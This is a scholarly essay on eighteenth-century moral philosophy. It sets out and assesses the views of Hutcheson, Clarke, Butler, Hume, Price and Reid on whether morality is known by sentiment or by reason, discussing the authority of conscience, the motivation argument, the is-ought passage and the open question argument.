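Hutcheson said that he meant his criticism of Clarke as a "necessary Explication" of Clarke's scheme, not as opposition to it, since he found talk of fitness unintelligible unless people had a moral sense. Sheridan (2007), in *The Metaphysical Morality of Francis Hutcheson*, accepts this account. She argues that the two men disagreed about how we know right from wrong but agreed about what underlies the distinction, since both thought that God had designed every creature for a place in an orderly whole. Hutcheson compares benevolence with gravity, which also has to act more strongly on what is near if the system is to hold together. On Sheridan's reading, he explains why a relation between two people should strike us as morally important, which Clarke had not done.

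Boeker finds this too broad. Belief in cosmic order was common, and Hutcheson could have taken it from Shaftesbury or from Marcus Aurelius, whose *Meditations* he helped to translate. She also thinks Hutcheson and Clarke disagreed about something basic. Clarke's fitnesses arise from eternal relations between things. Hutcheson held that relations are ideas that come to us when we compare things, not real qualities of the things themselves. For example, we compare two oranges and think "bigger". Tilley suspects that Hutcheson was being polite. If the only defensible accounts of fitness require a moral sense, then Clarke was wrong to say that reason perceives fitness, and Tilley thinks Hutcheson knew this.

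One passage in Sheridan's evidence counts against her. Hutcheson says that the pleasure we take in regular forms depends on God's choice, not on any necessity in the forms. He was writing about beauty, but Sheridan treats the moral sense as a branch of the same theory. Clarke could not have said this about virtue, because he held that even God can't make cruelty fitting. Balguy's concern was that, on Hutcheson's view, God could make us admire cruelty, even though he would not.

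Cockburn made a related complaint in a letter of 1747. She called Hutcheson's moral sense a blind instinct because it acts "without judgement by a kind of Taste", and doubted whether it was the same thing as conscience. Boeker defends Hutcheson by saying that he used instincts to explain why people act and the moral sense to explain why they approve. She adds that the moral sense isn't blind, since it responds to particular actions. But this doesn't quite answer Cockburn, because taste also responds to particular things, and she wanted something in us that could judge taste.

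### Butler on strength and authority

Joseph Butler thought we have something that can correct or overrule a moral feeling. He preached at the Rolls Chapel in London and published *Fifteen Sermons* in 1726, the year after the Burnet letters. As a student he had corresponded with Clarke. In a preface added in 1729, he says that a moralist can begin from either the abstract relations of things or the facts of human nature, and that both ways lead to the same conclusions. He mostly began from human nature.

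Butler describes human nature as a system with several kinds of parts. Particular passions and appetites aim at particular things, as hunger aims at food. Self-love is a cool, general concern for one's own happiness. It depends on the particular passions, because someone who wanted nothing except happiness would have nothing to be happy about. We also have benevolence, which Butler thinks is no more opposed to self-love than hunger is, since a person can find happiness in satisfying either. The last part is conscience, or reflection, by which we approve or disapprove of what we do. Butler thinks the most important fact about these parts is that conscience has authority over the rest. In his view, someone who lists the parts without mentioning this hasn't explained human nature, just as someone who lists the parts of a watch without saying how they fit together hasn't explained what a watch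 is.

Butler's argument begins with an animal that follows a bait into a trap. It acts according to its nature, because its appetite is the strongest thing in it. A man who foresees that some pleasure will ruin him, and takes it anyway, also follows his strongest desire. Yet Butler says this man acts unnaturally. The reason can't be only that he goes against self-love, one part of his nature, because a prudent man goes against appetite, another part, without acting unnaturally. So self-love must be superior to appetite in some way that doesn't depend on which of them wins. Butler compares this with the difference between power and authority in a state, where a mob may overpower a magistrate without acquiring any right to govern.

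Butler then makes the same claim for conscience, which he thinks is superior to every other principle in us. To show what follows if we deny this, he imagines a man who murders his father because some passion is stronger than his conscience. If our motives differed only in strength, the murder would suit this man's nature as well as looking after his father would suit a dutiful son's. Butler expects nobody to accept this conclusion.

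Butler thought Shaftesbury had left out the authority of conscience. Shaftesbury had shown that virtue makes people happy, but admitted that he had no remedy for a sceptic who doubted this in his own case. Butler replied that the sceptic would still be under an obligation, because his conscience would still condemn him. The sceptic could hardly doubt that he disapproved of vice, even if he was unsure whether it would make him unhappy.

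### Why benevolence is not the whole of virtue

Hutcheson thought that we approve only of benevolence. Butler rejects this in a short dissertation on the nature of virtue, which he published with *The Analogy of Religion* in 1736 and Selby-Bigge prints after the sermons. Butler imagines a man who takes the fruit of somebody's labour by fraud or violence and gives it to a third person, expecting that person's pleasure to make up for the victim's whole loss, including his vexation. In the imagined case, no other harm follows. Butler says that the act is plainly vicious, but Hutcheson would find it hard to say what is wrong with it.

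In Butler's other example, two men compete for something that would benefit each of them equally. A stranger who went out of his way to help one of them would be a busybody, but a friend, or someone who owed one of them a kindness, would be right to help, even though the amount of happiness is the same in both cases. Butler concludes that we condemn falsehood, injustice and unprovoked violence, and approve of kindness to some people more than to others, without working out what will produce the most happiness.

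Butler allows that God may care only about happiness. God might have foreseen that people would be happier if they hated injustice for its own sake, and made them that way. But it wouldn't follow that we should try to calculate for ourselves what would produce the most happiness. Butler warns that murder, perjury and even persecution sometimes look as though they would do more good than harm.

Hutcheson could reply that we hate fraud because it generally hurts people, and that the feeling carries over to the occasional case where it doesn't. That may be where the feeling came from, but he had appealed to what people actually approve of, and by that test Butler's examples count against him. The examples also allow Hutcheson's two disputants to argue about whether the judge was fair and whether the prisoner deserved to hang, as well as how much good the hanging did.

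### Whether conscience has the authority it claims

Butler argues well that authority and strength are different things, but his case for giving the authority to conscience is much weaker. The man in the trap shows at most that prudence ranks above appetite. About conscience, Butler mostly says that we can't form an idea of it without thinking of it as judging and directing the rest of our nature. This seems to describe accurately what it is like to have a conscience, but we can understand a claim to authority without accepting it, as we can with a pretender's claim to a throne. The murder is better evidence, since most people think that something worse has happened there than a weak motive losing to a strong one. Even so, it only shows that they *believe* conscience should win.

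Butler also answers that God assigned us conscience as our guide. Believers might accept this, but it revives Hutcheson's problem. If we trust conscience because a good God gave it to us, we need a way to know that he is good, and Butler would presumably have us judge his goodness by conscience.

Butler thinks that an honest man who asks himself, before acting, whether what he is about to do is right will nearly always find the correct answer. The exceptions he allows are superstition and partiality to oneself. King David showed such partiality when he was furious at the rich man in the prophet Nathan's story, who stole a poor man's only lamb, but didn't notice that he had done something worse himself. To guard against this, Butler advises us to imagine somebody else doing what we propose to do, or to imagine ourselves on the receiving end. Superstition is harder to correct. A persecutor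 may ask himself the question honestly and answer that God wants the heretic burned. Butler can tell him that the good results won't excuse the injustice, but if the man sincerely sees no injustice, Butler has nothing higher than conscience to appeal to. Burnet would have said that this is why we need reason.

### The loan

Butler handles the case of the loan more easily than Hutcheson does. A borrower who keeps a miser's money to feed his own children is much like the man who takes one person's property to give to another. The borrower got the money honestly, but he keeps it by breaking his promise to repay it. Butler doesn't need to show that keeping it would do harm, either in this case or as a general practice, because on his view conscience condemns the fraud directly, even if no one else knows about it.

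The borrower may ask why he should listen to conscience if he would be happier keeping the money. In the eleventh sermon Butler concedes that when we sit down "in a cool hour" we can't justify any pursuit to ourselves until we are convinced that it will make us happy, or at least won't make us unhappy. Readers have long argued over whether he meant this or was humouring an audience that thought highly of self-interest. He believed that conscience and self-love agree in the end, because God will make sure of it in the next life if not in this one. A borrower who expects no next life might therefore decide in a cool hour to keep the money. Butler holds in his preface that this man would still be obliged to repay it, but the sermon suggests that he couldn't justify doing so to himself.

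## Hume's arguments that morality does not come from reason

Burnet wanted reason to test our moral feelings, and Butler's sincere persecutor shows why someone might want such a test. Hume denied that reason alone could provide it. He set out his arguments in the *Treatise* and returned to some of them in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), usually called the second *Enquiry*. He accepted that reason has a part in moral judgement, but argued that we need something else as well to tell virtue from vice.

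### Two operations of reason

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the opening section of the third book of the *Treatise*, Hume asks whether we distinguish virtue from vice by our ideas or by our impressions, which include sensations and passions. Reason works with ideas, and Hume thinks it does only two things. It compares ideas, as when we see that two and three make five, or it infers matters of fact from experience, as when we infer a fire from smoke.

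Hume's arguments depend heavily on this definition of reason. Clarke and Balguy thought the mind simply sees that it is unfit to kill an innocent man, and Hume asks which of the two operations this seeing belongs to. But he isn't always consistent in how he uses the word "reason". Pigden, in *Hume on Motivation and Virtue*, finds evidence for three meanings: all our ways of forming beliefs, only our ways of inferring new beliefs, or, most narrowly, only inference from ideas and not from impressions. On the two narrower meanings, some beliefs don't come from reason, so they might move us to act even if reason can't.

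### Why reasoning alone moves nobody

Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the second book, argues as follows:

1. Reason either compares ideas or infers causes and effects.
2. Comparing ideas affects what we do only by helping us judge causes and effects.
3. Knowing that one thing causes another doesn't move us if we are indifferent to both.
4. So reason alone never produces an action or a desire.

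A merchant adds up his account with someone only because he wants to know what sum will pay the debt.

Hume infers that reason can't resist a passion either. Only a push in the opposite direction could do that, and if reason could supply the push, it could also move us when no passion stood in the way. This is why he calls reason the "slave of the passions". When people say that their reason has conquered their passions, he thinks one passion has beaten another. Some passions, such as the love of life and kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reasoning. Pigden's example is a reformed smoker who turns down a cigarette. She thinks she is acting on reason alone, but she is acting on a calm desire to live and the belief that smoking can kill.

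If the premises are true, reasoning always needs help from a passion. The third premise is the easiest to doubt. Hume held that, logically, anything might cause anything, so he can defend this premise only by observation. But people do seem to learn things and then want what they didn't want before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, he says elsewhere in the *Treatise* that beliefs about future pleasure and pain cause passions.

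In *Hume on the Nature of Morality*, Radcliffe replies on Hume's behalf that the motivating force comes from pleasures we have already felt. Someone wants a cool drink on a hot day because she has enjoyed one before, and reasoning only directs her desire to a new glass. Pigden similarly argues that a man who knows he will want money in old age won't save any unless he already cares about his future self.

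Balguy would not have accepted this. Pigden quotes him asking whether we might still help a person in distress "merely from the reason of the thing" if we had no natural compassion. Neither side could easily test this, because the people we see helping others usually have some compassion.

### From motives to morals

Hume uses this conclusion as a premise in his best-known argument about morality:

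1. Moral distinctions influence our passions and actions.
2. Reason alone has no such influence.
3. An active principle can't rest on an inactive one.
4. So moral distinctions don't come from reason alone.

Hume supports the first premise by saying that the thought of duty often leads people to act, and the thought of injustice often stops them. He adds that nobody would take such pains to teach morality if it had no influence. But people also take pains to teach which mushrooms are poisonous. Reason can discover this, and the knowledge influences people because they already want to live. The thought that an action is unjust might likewise deter only those who already want to be just. Hume therefore seems to need the stronger claim that moral judgements move us without any further passion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this claim is controversial and that he gives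 no support for it. Pigden suggests that Hutcheson, whose discussion of exciting reasons is very close to Hume's, didn't use the motivation argument because he didn't believe that moral beliefs motivate.

The third premise has a different gap. Reasoning is something we do, whereas a moral judgement is a state we end up in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's page on anti-rationalist arguments notes that reasoning might not move us but still produce a judgement that does. Similarly, digging a pit doesn't break a horse's leg, but the pit may. Hume could reply that the digging does break the leg, indirectly. But then his second premise must mean that reason can't move us even indirectly, through any of its conclusions, and he can't know this until he knows whether moral judgements are among them.

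Sandis, in *Hume and the Debate on 'Motivating Reasons'*, uses Francis Snare's parody of the argument to show the problem. No fish interests me, trout do interest me, and therefore trout are not fish. The argument is valid, but anyone interested in trout should suspect the first premise. Similarly, a rationalist who finds that moral judgements move him can conclude that some products of reason move people.

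Rachel Cohon, another modern interpreter, avoids the gap by reading Hume as comparing two activities, reasoning and drawing moral distinctions. If the second moves us and the first doesn't, they can't be the same activity, whatever either of them produces. This is a neat repair, but a rationalist will still say that drawing moral distinctions is a kind of reasoning that does move us. Radcliffe doubts that Hume meant this, because he allows that reason contributes to action with a passion's help, and she thinks reason could do so only by supplying beliefs.

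Sandis takes Hume to mean that only beliefs derived from reason alone are unable to move us to act, which leaves room for moral beliefs that come partly from feeling and do move us. On this reading, and on Cohon's, a moral judgement can still be true or false. Many modern philosophers have taken the argument to show that moral judgements cannot be true or false, which is a stronger claim than Hume's conclusion.

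### Whether a passion can be false

Hume has another argument that reason can't oppose a passion, which doesn't depend on observing what moves people:

1. Reason discovers truth and falsehood.
2. Only something that represents a relation of ideas or a matter of fact can be true or false.
3. Passions, volitions and actions represent nothing.
4. So they can't be true or false, and can't agree with reason or contradict it.

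Hume says that his anger no more refers to another object than does his being thirsty or more than five feet tall. On his view, then, a man who would rather see the whole world perish than have his finger scratched doesn't offend against reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* explains that Hume thinks there are grounds for condemning this preference, but that reason alone doesn't supply them.

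In the third book he adds that actions can deserve praise or blame but can't be reasonable or unreasonable, so "blameable" and "unreasonable" don't mean the same thing. If his premises are true, this refutes anyone who, like Wollaston, thinks that a wicked action is a kind of falsehood. It is a much weaker objection to Clarke. A triangle isn't true or false either, but we can discover truths about triangles by reason. Similarly, even if a murder asserts nothing, the judgement that it is wrong may be true, and we may discover this by reason.

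The third premise is also hard to accept. Unlike a man's height, his anger is directed at someone and is about something. Hume can reply that only the accompanying judgement, that someone has insulted the man, refers to the world. But if we take away everything the anger is about, what is left may be hard to distinguish from bodily discomfort.

A belief can also be unreasonable without being false. A gambler who believes a horse will win because he dreamt it may be right, but his belief is still unreasonable. So a passion might be unreasonable too, even if it can't be false.

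Interpreters also disagree about what Hume would say of a man who wants to be healthy and knows that he needs exercise, but stays in bed. Some think Hume would call this contrary to reason. Others think that, in Hume's view, reason never requires an action, even in a case like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume never says whether such a man acts against reason.

### Mistakes about fruit

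A defender of reason might say that an action is unreasonable when it rests on a false belief. Hume imagines mistaking a disagreeable fruit in the distance for a delicious one, and also choosing a way of reaching it that won't work. The first mistake is about what he will enjoy and the second is about how to get it, and Hume says these are the only kinds of error that can enter into our reasoning about actions. If someone tells him what the fruit tastes like, he stops wanting it at once, without any struggle between reason and passion, and nobody would call him wicked for having wanted it.

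So vice doesn't consist in acting on false beliefs about facts. This holds even for careless mistakes. When a doctor poisons a patient because he didn't read the label, we blame him for caring too little, which is how Hutcheson had explained blame for unforeseen harm. A careful doctor would be innocent if a chemist had misled him. If an opponent says that vice comes from mistakes about right and wrong, Hume replies that there must already be a right and wrong to be mistaken about.

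Hume makes the same distinction with two killings in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, the first appendix to the second *Enquiry*. Oedipus killed Laius without knowing that Laius was his father, whereas Nero had Agrippina killed knowing that she was his mother. According to Hume, we detest Nero because we have feelings that he had lost, not because we see a relation that he had missed. Clarke would say that there is such a relation, the unfitness of killing one's mother, and that Nero either failed to see it or ignored it.

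### The sapling and its parent

Hume asks the rationalists to say exactly what this relation is. Some of them had compared morality to geometry and claimed that we can demonstrate moral truths.

1. If we can demonstrate that an action is vicious, its vice consists in a relation that allows of demonstration.
2. Only four relations do: resemblance, contrariety, degrees in a quality, and proportions in quantity or number.
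3. All four hold between lifeless things.
4. Lifeless things can't be vicious.
5. So vice doesn't consist in any of these relations.

If all this is right, nobody can prove moral truths in the way Euclid proved theorems. But Hume gives no proof here that his list of relations is complete, and he admits that he can't answer someone who believes in a further relation until that person says what it is. He sets two conditions for any such relation. It must hold only between the actions of a mind and things outside that mind, since otherwise lifeless things could be guilty. It must also influence every well-disposed mind, including God's, and Hume thinks that we can learn only from experience what influences a mind.

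Hume gives the example of an oak that drops a seed, which grows into a sapling that eventually overtops the oak and kills it. The sapling destroys the tree that produced it, just as a son who murders his father destroys the man who gave him life. Hume says the relations are the same in both cases, but nobody blames the sapling, so the son's guilt can't consist in those relations.

The obvious reply is that the sapling didn't choose to kill anything. Hume answers that the son's choice is only the cause of his action, as the laws of matter are the cause of the sapling's growth, and that different causes can produce the same relations. This answer fails because being the result of someone's choice is itself a relation, which the father's death has and the oak's doesn't. Hume has also just asked for a relation between the actions of a mind and something outside it. A son's intention to kill the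 man he knows to be his father seems to be such a relation, and a sapling has no intentions.

Hume then turns to animals, which have wills and appetites but commit incest without guilt. Someone might say they are innocent because they lack the reason to see that incest is wrong. Hume objects that it must already be wrong before anyone can see that it is, so animals would be guilty without knowing it. He thought this argument "entirely decisive". But an opponent can reply that animals are excused because they do not understand an ordinary fact, what it is to be someone's sister. Hume himself excuses Oedipus for not knowing a fact of the same kind.

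The appendix contains a better example, because it involves only human beings. An ungrateful man returns ill will for goodwill, which is a relation of contrariety. Someone who returns good for ill stands in the same relation, and we often praise him. A rationalist will say that ill for good is a different relation from good for ill, and that only the first is wrong. That seems correct, but Hume can then ask what makes it wrong. If the rationalist answers that it breaks the rule of right, which reason discovers by examining moral relations, his explanation is circular. If he answers that we simply see that it is wrong, he may still be right, but he has given up the demonstrations that the comparison with geometry seemed to make possible.

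### Looking for the vice in a murder

Perhaps reason infers that an action is vicious from experience, as a doctor infers a disease from its symptoms. Hume rejects this as well:

1. If reason infers vice from experience, vice is a matter of fact about the action.
2. When we examine a wilful murder, we find only certain passions, motives, volitions and thoughts.
3. None of these is the vice.
4. So vice isn't a matter of fact about the action that reason could infer.

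Hume says that we find vice only when we look into ourselves and notice a feeling of disapproval. He compares vice with colours and sounds, which the philosophers of his time regarded as perceptions in the mind.

The third premise needs defending, since one might think that the murderer's malice *is* the vice. Hume gives a reason to doubt this in his appendix, where he says that ill will isn't always a crime and becomes ingratitude only when we direct it at someone who has shown us goodwill. But this may show only that vice is a more complicated fact than malice.

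Hume also asks when the crime of Catiline, the Roman conspirator Cicero denounced, began to exist, and what had become of it a few months later, when everyone involved had changed his mind or died. But a debt is still owed even though nobody can point to it, so being unable to locate a crime doesn't show that there was none.

Even if the premises hold, reason may play a larger part in recognizing vice than Hume's conclusion suggests. It is a matter of fact that murder arouses disapproval, and once people have felt that disapproval often enough, they can infer that a murder they haven't examined would arouse it too, just as someone in a dark cellar can infer from the label that a wine is red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's page accepts that Hume's argument leaves this possibility open. The argument shows at most that we couldn't have discovered vice in the first place without feeling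 anything, but that would be enough to refute Clarke.

### Whether reason does anything else

The arguments about relations and matters of fact both rely on the claim that reason has only two operations, and critics have often called this view of reason too narrow. Price and Reid later said that the understanding grasps some moral truths directly. Followers of Immanuel Kant say that we also reason about what to do, and that reason rules out acting on a principle that not everyone could consistently adopt.

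An opponent of Hume who proposes a third operation has to show that it is a kind of reasoning and that it gives acceptable verdicts. The same encyclopedia page reports two objections to Kant's test. Simon Blackburn imagines that credit card companies profit only from interest and late fees. If everyone resolved to pay the whole bill every month, the companies would collapse and nobody could carry out the resolution, though there is nothing wrong with making it. Jesse Prinz adds that everyone could kick every child they saw on the street without making child-kicking impossible. These examples don't prove that there is no third operation, but Hume was reasonable to want a working example before accepting one.

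### From "is" to "ought"

Hume ends the section with an observation about how moralists argue. They begin with claims about God or human affairs, all of which say what *is* so, and then suddenly start saying what people *ought* to do. His complaint seems to be this:

1. The usual systems of morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be.
2. "Ought" expresses a new relation, which is entirely different from those in the earlier claims.
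3. A writer who introduces a new relation should explain how it follows from the others.
4. These writers don't explain it.
5. So they haven't shown that reason discovers the difference between virtue and vice.

The man who borrowed money promised to return it, and most people would go straight from "he promised" to "he ought to pay". Hume asks what leads them from the first to the second.

On the most common twentieth-century reading, Hume means that no moral conclusion follows from purely factual premises. Several philosophers, including R. M. Hare, have called this "Hume's Law", and some have concluded that moral judgements don't state facts at all. If this is what Hume meant, the second premise is a problem for him. Pigden points out that Hume elsewhere explains obligation as the displeasure we feel when someone neglects an action. On that definition, a fact about what would displease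 a suitable spectator does imply an "ought".

Pigden therefore thinks that Hume was making a smaller point about logic. Logicians of the time held that the conclusion of a valid argument contains nothing that is missing from the premises. Hume believed he had already shown that no moral truths are self-evident. On Pigden's reading, he was now also ruling out Locke's suggestion that we might deduce morality from self-evident truths that are not moral. Radcliffe reads the passage as advice about discovery, namely that we connect facts with values by feeling and not by reasoning.

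These more limited readings fit the text better. Hume's last sentence concludes only that the distinction between virtue and vice isn't based merely on the relations of objects and isn't perceived by reason. He also draws conclusions about virtue from facts about human nature throughout his writings, which would be strange if he thought such inferences were never legitimate. On any of these readings, the passage alone doesn't refute Clarke, who openly claimed to see that certain conduct suits certain relations. If that is self-evident, Clarke started with a moral premise, and Hume has to rely on his earlier arguments to challenge it.

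### What reason does before the verdict

At the start of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume suspects that reason and sentiment "concur in almost all moral determinations". In the appendix, he explains what each contributes. We use reason to work out the effects of an action or practice, which can be very difficult. Single acts of justice often do harm at first, as repaying a debauchee might, and society benefits only because many people follow the general rule. Lawyers and politicians argue at length about such questions. But we would be indifferent to the answers if we didn't care what happened to people. Hume thinks a feeling for the happiness of mankind makes us prefer useful practices to harmful ones.

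Reason also has to establish the facts of a particular case before we can feel approval or blame. If one man has killed another, we should suspend judgement until we know whether the dead man attacked first. Once we know all the circumstances, Hume says, reason has nothing left to do, and we feel approval or blame. Someone who makes a moral judgement discovers no further fact or relation, unlike a geometer, who uses the known properties of a triangle to discover an unknown one. Hume compares this with judging beauty, since Euclid explained every property of the circle without saying whether it is beautiful.

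This describes a jury fairly well, at least while it is still finding out who struck the first blow. It is less convincing about someone who has to decide what to do. Hume's own example is a man wondering whether to help his brother or his benefactor. The man may know everything relevant about both and still be unsure, and he will probably keep thinking. Hume can say that the man is going over the circumstances again, or that two of his feelings conflict. But Hume also describes him as trying to determine the "superior duty", which sounds as though he still has something to find out.

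## Moral judgement as an act of the understanding: Price and Reid

Richard Price, a dissenting (non-Anglican Protestant) minister who also worked on probability and life insurance, argued in *A Review of the Principal Questions in Morals* (1758) that we perceive right and wrong by the understanding. He thought that the man choosing between his brother and his benefactor does have something to find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Price* (2019) quotes his claim that "truth and right in all circumstances, require one determinate way of acting", even if nobody can tell which way that is.

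Price agreed with Hutcheson that we approve of some actions immediately, without thinking of our own advantage, and that our reasons for approving must come to an end somewhere. He also agreed that right and wrong are simple ideas, and challenged anyone who doubted it to define "right" without using a synonym. But Hutcheson had assumed that if we perceive virtue immediately, we must perceive it by a sense. Price thought this hasty, because the understanding might also perceive some things immediately.

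### Ideas that no sense supplies

Price looks for simple ideas that couldn't have come from either of Locke's two sources, the senses and reflection. When one body strikes another, we see the first arrive and the second move, but we don't see the first *make* the second move. Repeating the experiment a million times would only show us the same sequence. Yet we are certain that something caused the second body to move. Price infers that we get the idea of a cause from the understanding, through which we see that every change must have one.

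Price's other main example is equality. A straight line that meets another makes two angles, which together equal two right angles. When the understanding compares them and sees this, it acquires the idea of equality, which is different from the idea of either angle. He adds that the eye can't judge sounds and the ear can't judge colours, so whatever compares a sound with a colour can't be a sense.

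Price distinguishes this immediate perception, which he calls intuition, from deduction. Deduction traces relations we already have ideas of, so it can't give us a new simple idea. He complains that writers who deny that moral ideas come from reason are usually thinking only of deduction. This is his answer to Hume's claim that reason only compares ideas and infers matters of fact. If comparing angles can give us the new idea of equality, considering an action in its circumstances might give us the idea of right.

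Equality is a more useful example for Price than causation. Hume agreed with Price that we never see one event produce another, but he traced our idea of their connection to a habit of expecting the second after the first. Price replies that nothing is more certain than that every event must have a cause, and that no argument can help someone who denies it. Hume could accept that we learn about equality by comparing things, and then ask what relation "right" stands for. Price can't say much more about what "right" means, because he thinks the idea is simple. His examples therefore show at most that the understanding *could* be the source of moral ideas.

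### Is rightness like a colour?

To show that moral ideas come from the understanding, Price asks readers to notice what happens when they think that gratitude is right. He finds it "scarcely conceivable" that anyone could consider this impartially and conclude that he was only receiving an impression from a sense. Price grants that pleasure usually accompanies the thought, but says that confusing the two is like confusing a theorem with the pleasure of discovering it. He would give the same answer to Hume, who argued that when we look for the vice in a murder, we find only our own disapproval.

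Hume's comparison with colours is a problem for this appeal to experience. Colours also seem to belong to objects, and Price agrees with the philosophers who say that they don't. He replies that a coloured body is, strictly speaking, as absurd as a "square sound", because colours are sensations and matter has none. Calling an action right, he says, involves no such absurdity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this begs the question, because if rightness is a feeling in the observer, it is just as absurd to ascribe it to an action.

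The encyclopedia also describes a better view that a defender of feeling could adopt. On this view, redness is the power of a surface to look red to us, and wrongness is the power of an action to arouse our disapproval. Actions would then really be wrong, as they seem to be. Price's appeal to experience doesn't count against this view, so he needs his other arguments against it.

### If "right" meant "commanded"

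One of Price's arguments is about definitions. Suppose that "right" means "commanded by God". Then "it is right to do what God commands" means only that doing what God commands is doing what God commands. If "right" means "productive of happiness", "it is right to produce happiness" is just as empty. Price calls such statements "most trifling". But people who make them think they are making a substantive claim, and someone who knows exactly what a ruler has commanded can still sensibly ask whether it would be right to obey.

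Philosophers now call this the Open Question Argument and usually associate it with G. E. Moore in the twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Price with discovering it, which slightly overstates his originality, since Hutcheson had already made much the same complaint about calling God's laws good.

The argument applies to Locke, who defined moral good as conformity to a law, and to Paley, who later said that "right" means only conformity to the rule we go by. It doesn't apply to everyone who bases morality on God's will or on happiness because, as Price recognises, they may be telling us which actions are right instead of what "right" means. Berkeley can say that we ought to follow the rules God made for our general well-being without treating this as a definition, and Hutcheson's rule about the greatest happiness isn't a definition either. Price argues against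 these views by appealing to particular duties, such as gratitude, truthfulness and justice, which he thinks bind us independently of the happiness they produce.

The argument is inconclusive even against definitions, because it assumes that people who understand two expressions will notice if they mean the same thing. People used the word "probable" well before mathematicians defined it, and could sensibly have wondered whether a proposed definition was correct. A correct definition of "right" might likewise surprise us. Price does show that nobody can establish such a definition merely by stating it.

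### A sense that God might have made differently

Price renewed Balguy's objection to Hutcheson that God could have given us the opposite moral feelings. Price concluded that, on Hutcheson's theory, all actions are indifferent in themselves. God sees things as they are, so he would know this and couldn't approve or disapprove of anything that he or his creatures did. Even God's benevolence, to which Hutcheson had appealed, would be a mere inclination, because nothing about happiness would make it worth choosing.

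Hutcheson might be content with a God who simply is kind. Hume went further, telling Hutcheson in a letter of 1740 that their theory gave no reason to think God shares our moral sentiments. So Price had correctly identified a consequence of the theory, but Hume accepted it.

Price also warned that people who trace moral perceptions to our constitution may do the same with the rest of knowledge, as the ancient philosopher Protagoras did. He asked why someone who distrusts his understanding's judgement that needless cruelty is wrong should trust it about any other self-evident truth. One answer is that people who disagree about a sum can check it together. Price would have to reply that they can do this only because they already trust their understanding at each step.

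### Reid on what a sense can do

Price argued that the senses don't judge at all. A sense, he wrote, "lies prostrate under its object". The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid took the opposite view of the senses but came to a similar conclusion about morality in his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788). According to *Reid's Ethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, revised by Terence Cuneo in May 2026), Reid holds that the outer senses give us beliefs as well as sensations. Someone who puts a hand on a table feels a pressure, hardly notices the feeling, and immediately believes that the table is hard. Reid therefore saw no harm in keeping the name "moral sense".

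The moral sense works from people's behaviour and expressions. We see how a man treats his neighbours and believe that he is kind, without going through an argument, just as we judge one person to be open and another cunning. Cuneo explains that, for Reid, approval combines a judgement that someone has behaved well, a disposition to do that person good, and a pleasant feeling. Reid says that "both the feeling and the esteem depend upon the judgment we form" of the person's conduct.

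This reverses Hutcheson's order, but it is hard to find a case that decides between the two views. When the onlooker learns that the rescuer at the river was only after money, she loses her pleasure in what he did. Reid can say that her moral judgement changed and that her feeling changed as a result. Hutcheson can say that her belief about the man's motive changed, and that this ordinary belief was enough to change her feeling.

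Reid's last chapter, titled "Moral approval implies a real judgment" in the modernised edition of his *Morals*, has a better argument against the view that approval is only a feeling. He compares saying that a man acted well with saying that the man's conduct gave me an agreeable feeling. The first statement is about the man, and the second is about me. If you deny the first, you disagree with me about his conduct, but if you deny the second, you are calling me a liar, since I presumably know what I felt. So the two statements can't mean the same thing.

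This refutes the view that moral statements report the speaker's own feelings at the time. It doesn't refute the view that they express a feeling without reporting it, or the view that they describe how a suitable spectator would feel. Two people can disagree about how a spectator would feel without either accusing the other of lying.

Reid needs another argument for that last view, and Cuneo traces the one he uses to Balguy and Price. Reid says it is a necessary truth that people ought to keep their promises in ordinary conditions. If wrongness depended on our feelings, promise-breaking would be innocent in a world where God had made us indifferent to it. But it would still be wrong there. A follower of Hutcheson can agree that *we* condemn promise-breaking even in that imaginary world, because we judge it with our actual feelings, but he can't so easily explain why the people in it would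 be mistaken.

Reid also denied that reason only finds the means to ends that our passions set. He thought reason gives us two ends of its own, our good on the whole and our duty. An animal follows its strongest impulse. Only a rational being can seek its good on the whole, because this requires surveying and comparing its past, present and future. Hume could answer that reason forms the idea of a good life but a calm passion makes us want it.

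Reid objected to a similar claim, that the strongest motive always wins. If the only test of a motive's strength is whether it wins, the claim means only that the strongest motive is the strongest motive. Likewise, if Hume counts anything that moves us as a passion, his claim that only passions move us is true by definition. Hume does offer some independent evidence, since he says that calm passions such as kindness to children are instincts we can recognise by their effects. But he can't assume that a regard for duty is another calm passion.

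### First principles and people who deny them

Reid thought that moral reasoning has to start from self-evident principles, and listed eleven "without pretending to a complete enumeration". Three of them are:

- We ought to prefer a greater good to a lesser one, even if it is more distant.
- Each of us ought to do as much good, and as little harm, as possible to the societies we belong to.
- We ought to treat another person as we would judge it right for him to treat us, if we changed places.

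Reid called the last of these first principles the most comprehensive, but he didn't try to derive the others from it. He said a system of morals is more like botany, where the arrangement merely helps us understand and remember, than like geometry, where later parts depend on earlier ones. This is a sensible retreat from Clarke's comparison of morals with mathematics, though Reid also calls the first principles the foundations of all moral reasoning. Cuneo doubts that anyone can reconcile everything Reid says about them.

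Reid replies to sceptics that we have to trust some of our natural faculties to reason at all, and that it would be arbitrary to trust reasoning but not perception, since "they came both out of the same shop". He extends this argument to the moral sense, adding that people largely agree about its basic principles. Price says something similar about disagreement. The principles themselves are self-evident, but when they conflict, we may be unable to tell which should give way. He compares them with physical forces. If several forces act on a body in different directions, we may not know where it will go, but we don't conclude that force doesn't exist.

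This explains many disputes about particular cases, but it doesn't give us a way to correct Butler's sincere persecutor. He may accept all three of Reid's principles, believe that burning a heretic protects society, and honestly judge that he would deserve the same if he were a heretic himself.

Disagreement about the principles is a bigger problem. Price thought that keeping promises is right in itself. Paley, another clergyman who had thought hard about the subject, derived the duty from God's wish for our happiness, and Sidgwick later did not find it self-evident. Price could say that they hadn't considered the matter properly, but they could say the same of him, and neither side can point to a faulty step in a proof. Cuneo suggests reading Reid's principles as boundaries of moral thought, so that a person who rejects enough of them isn't a moral agent at all. That might be true of someone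 who sees nothing wrong with torture, but it obviously isn't true of Paley.

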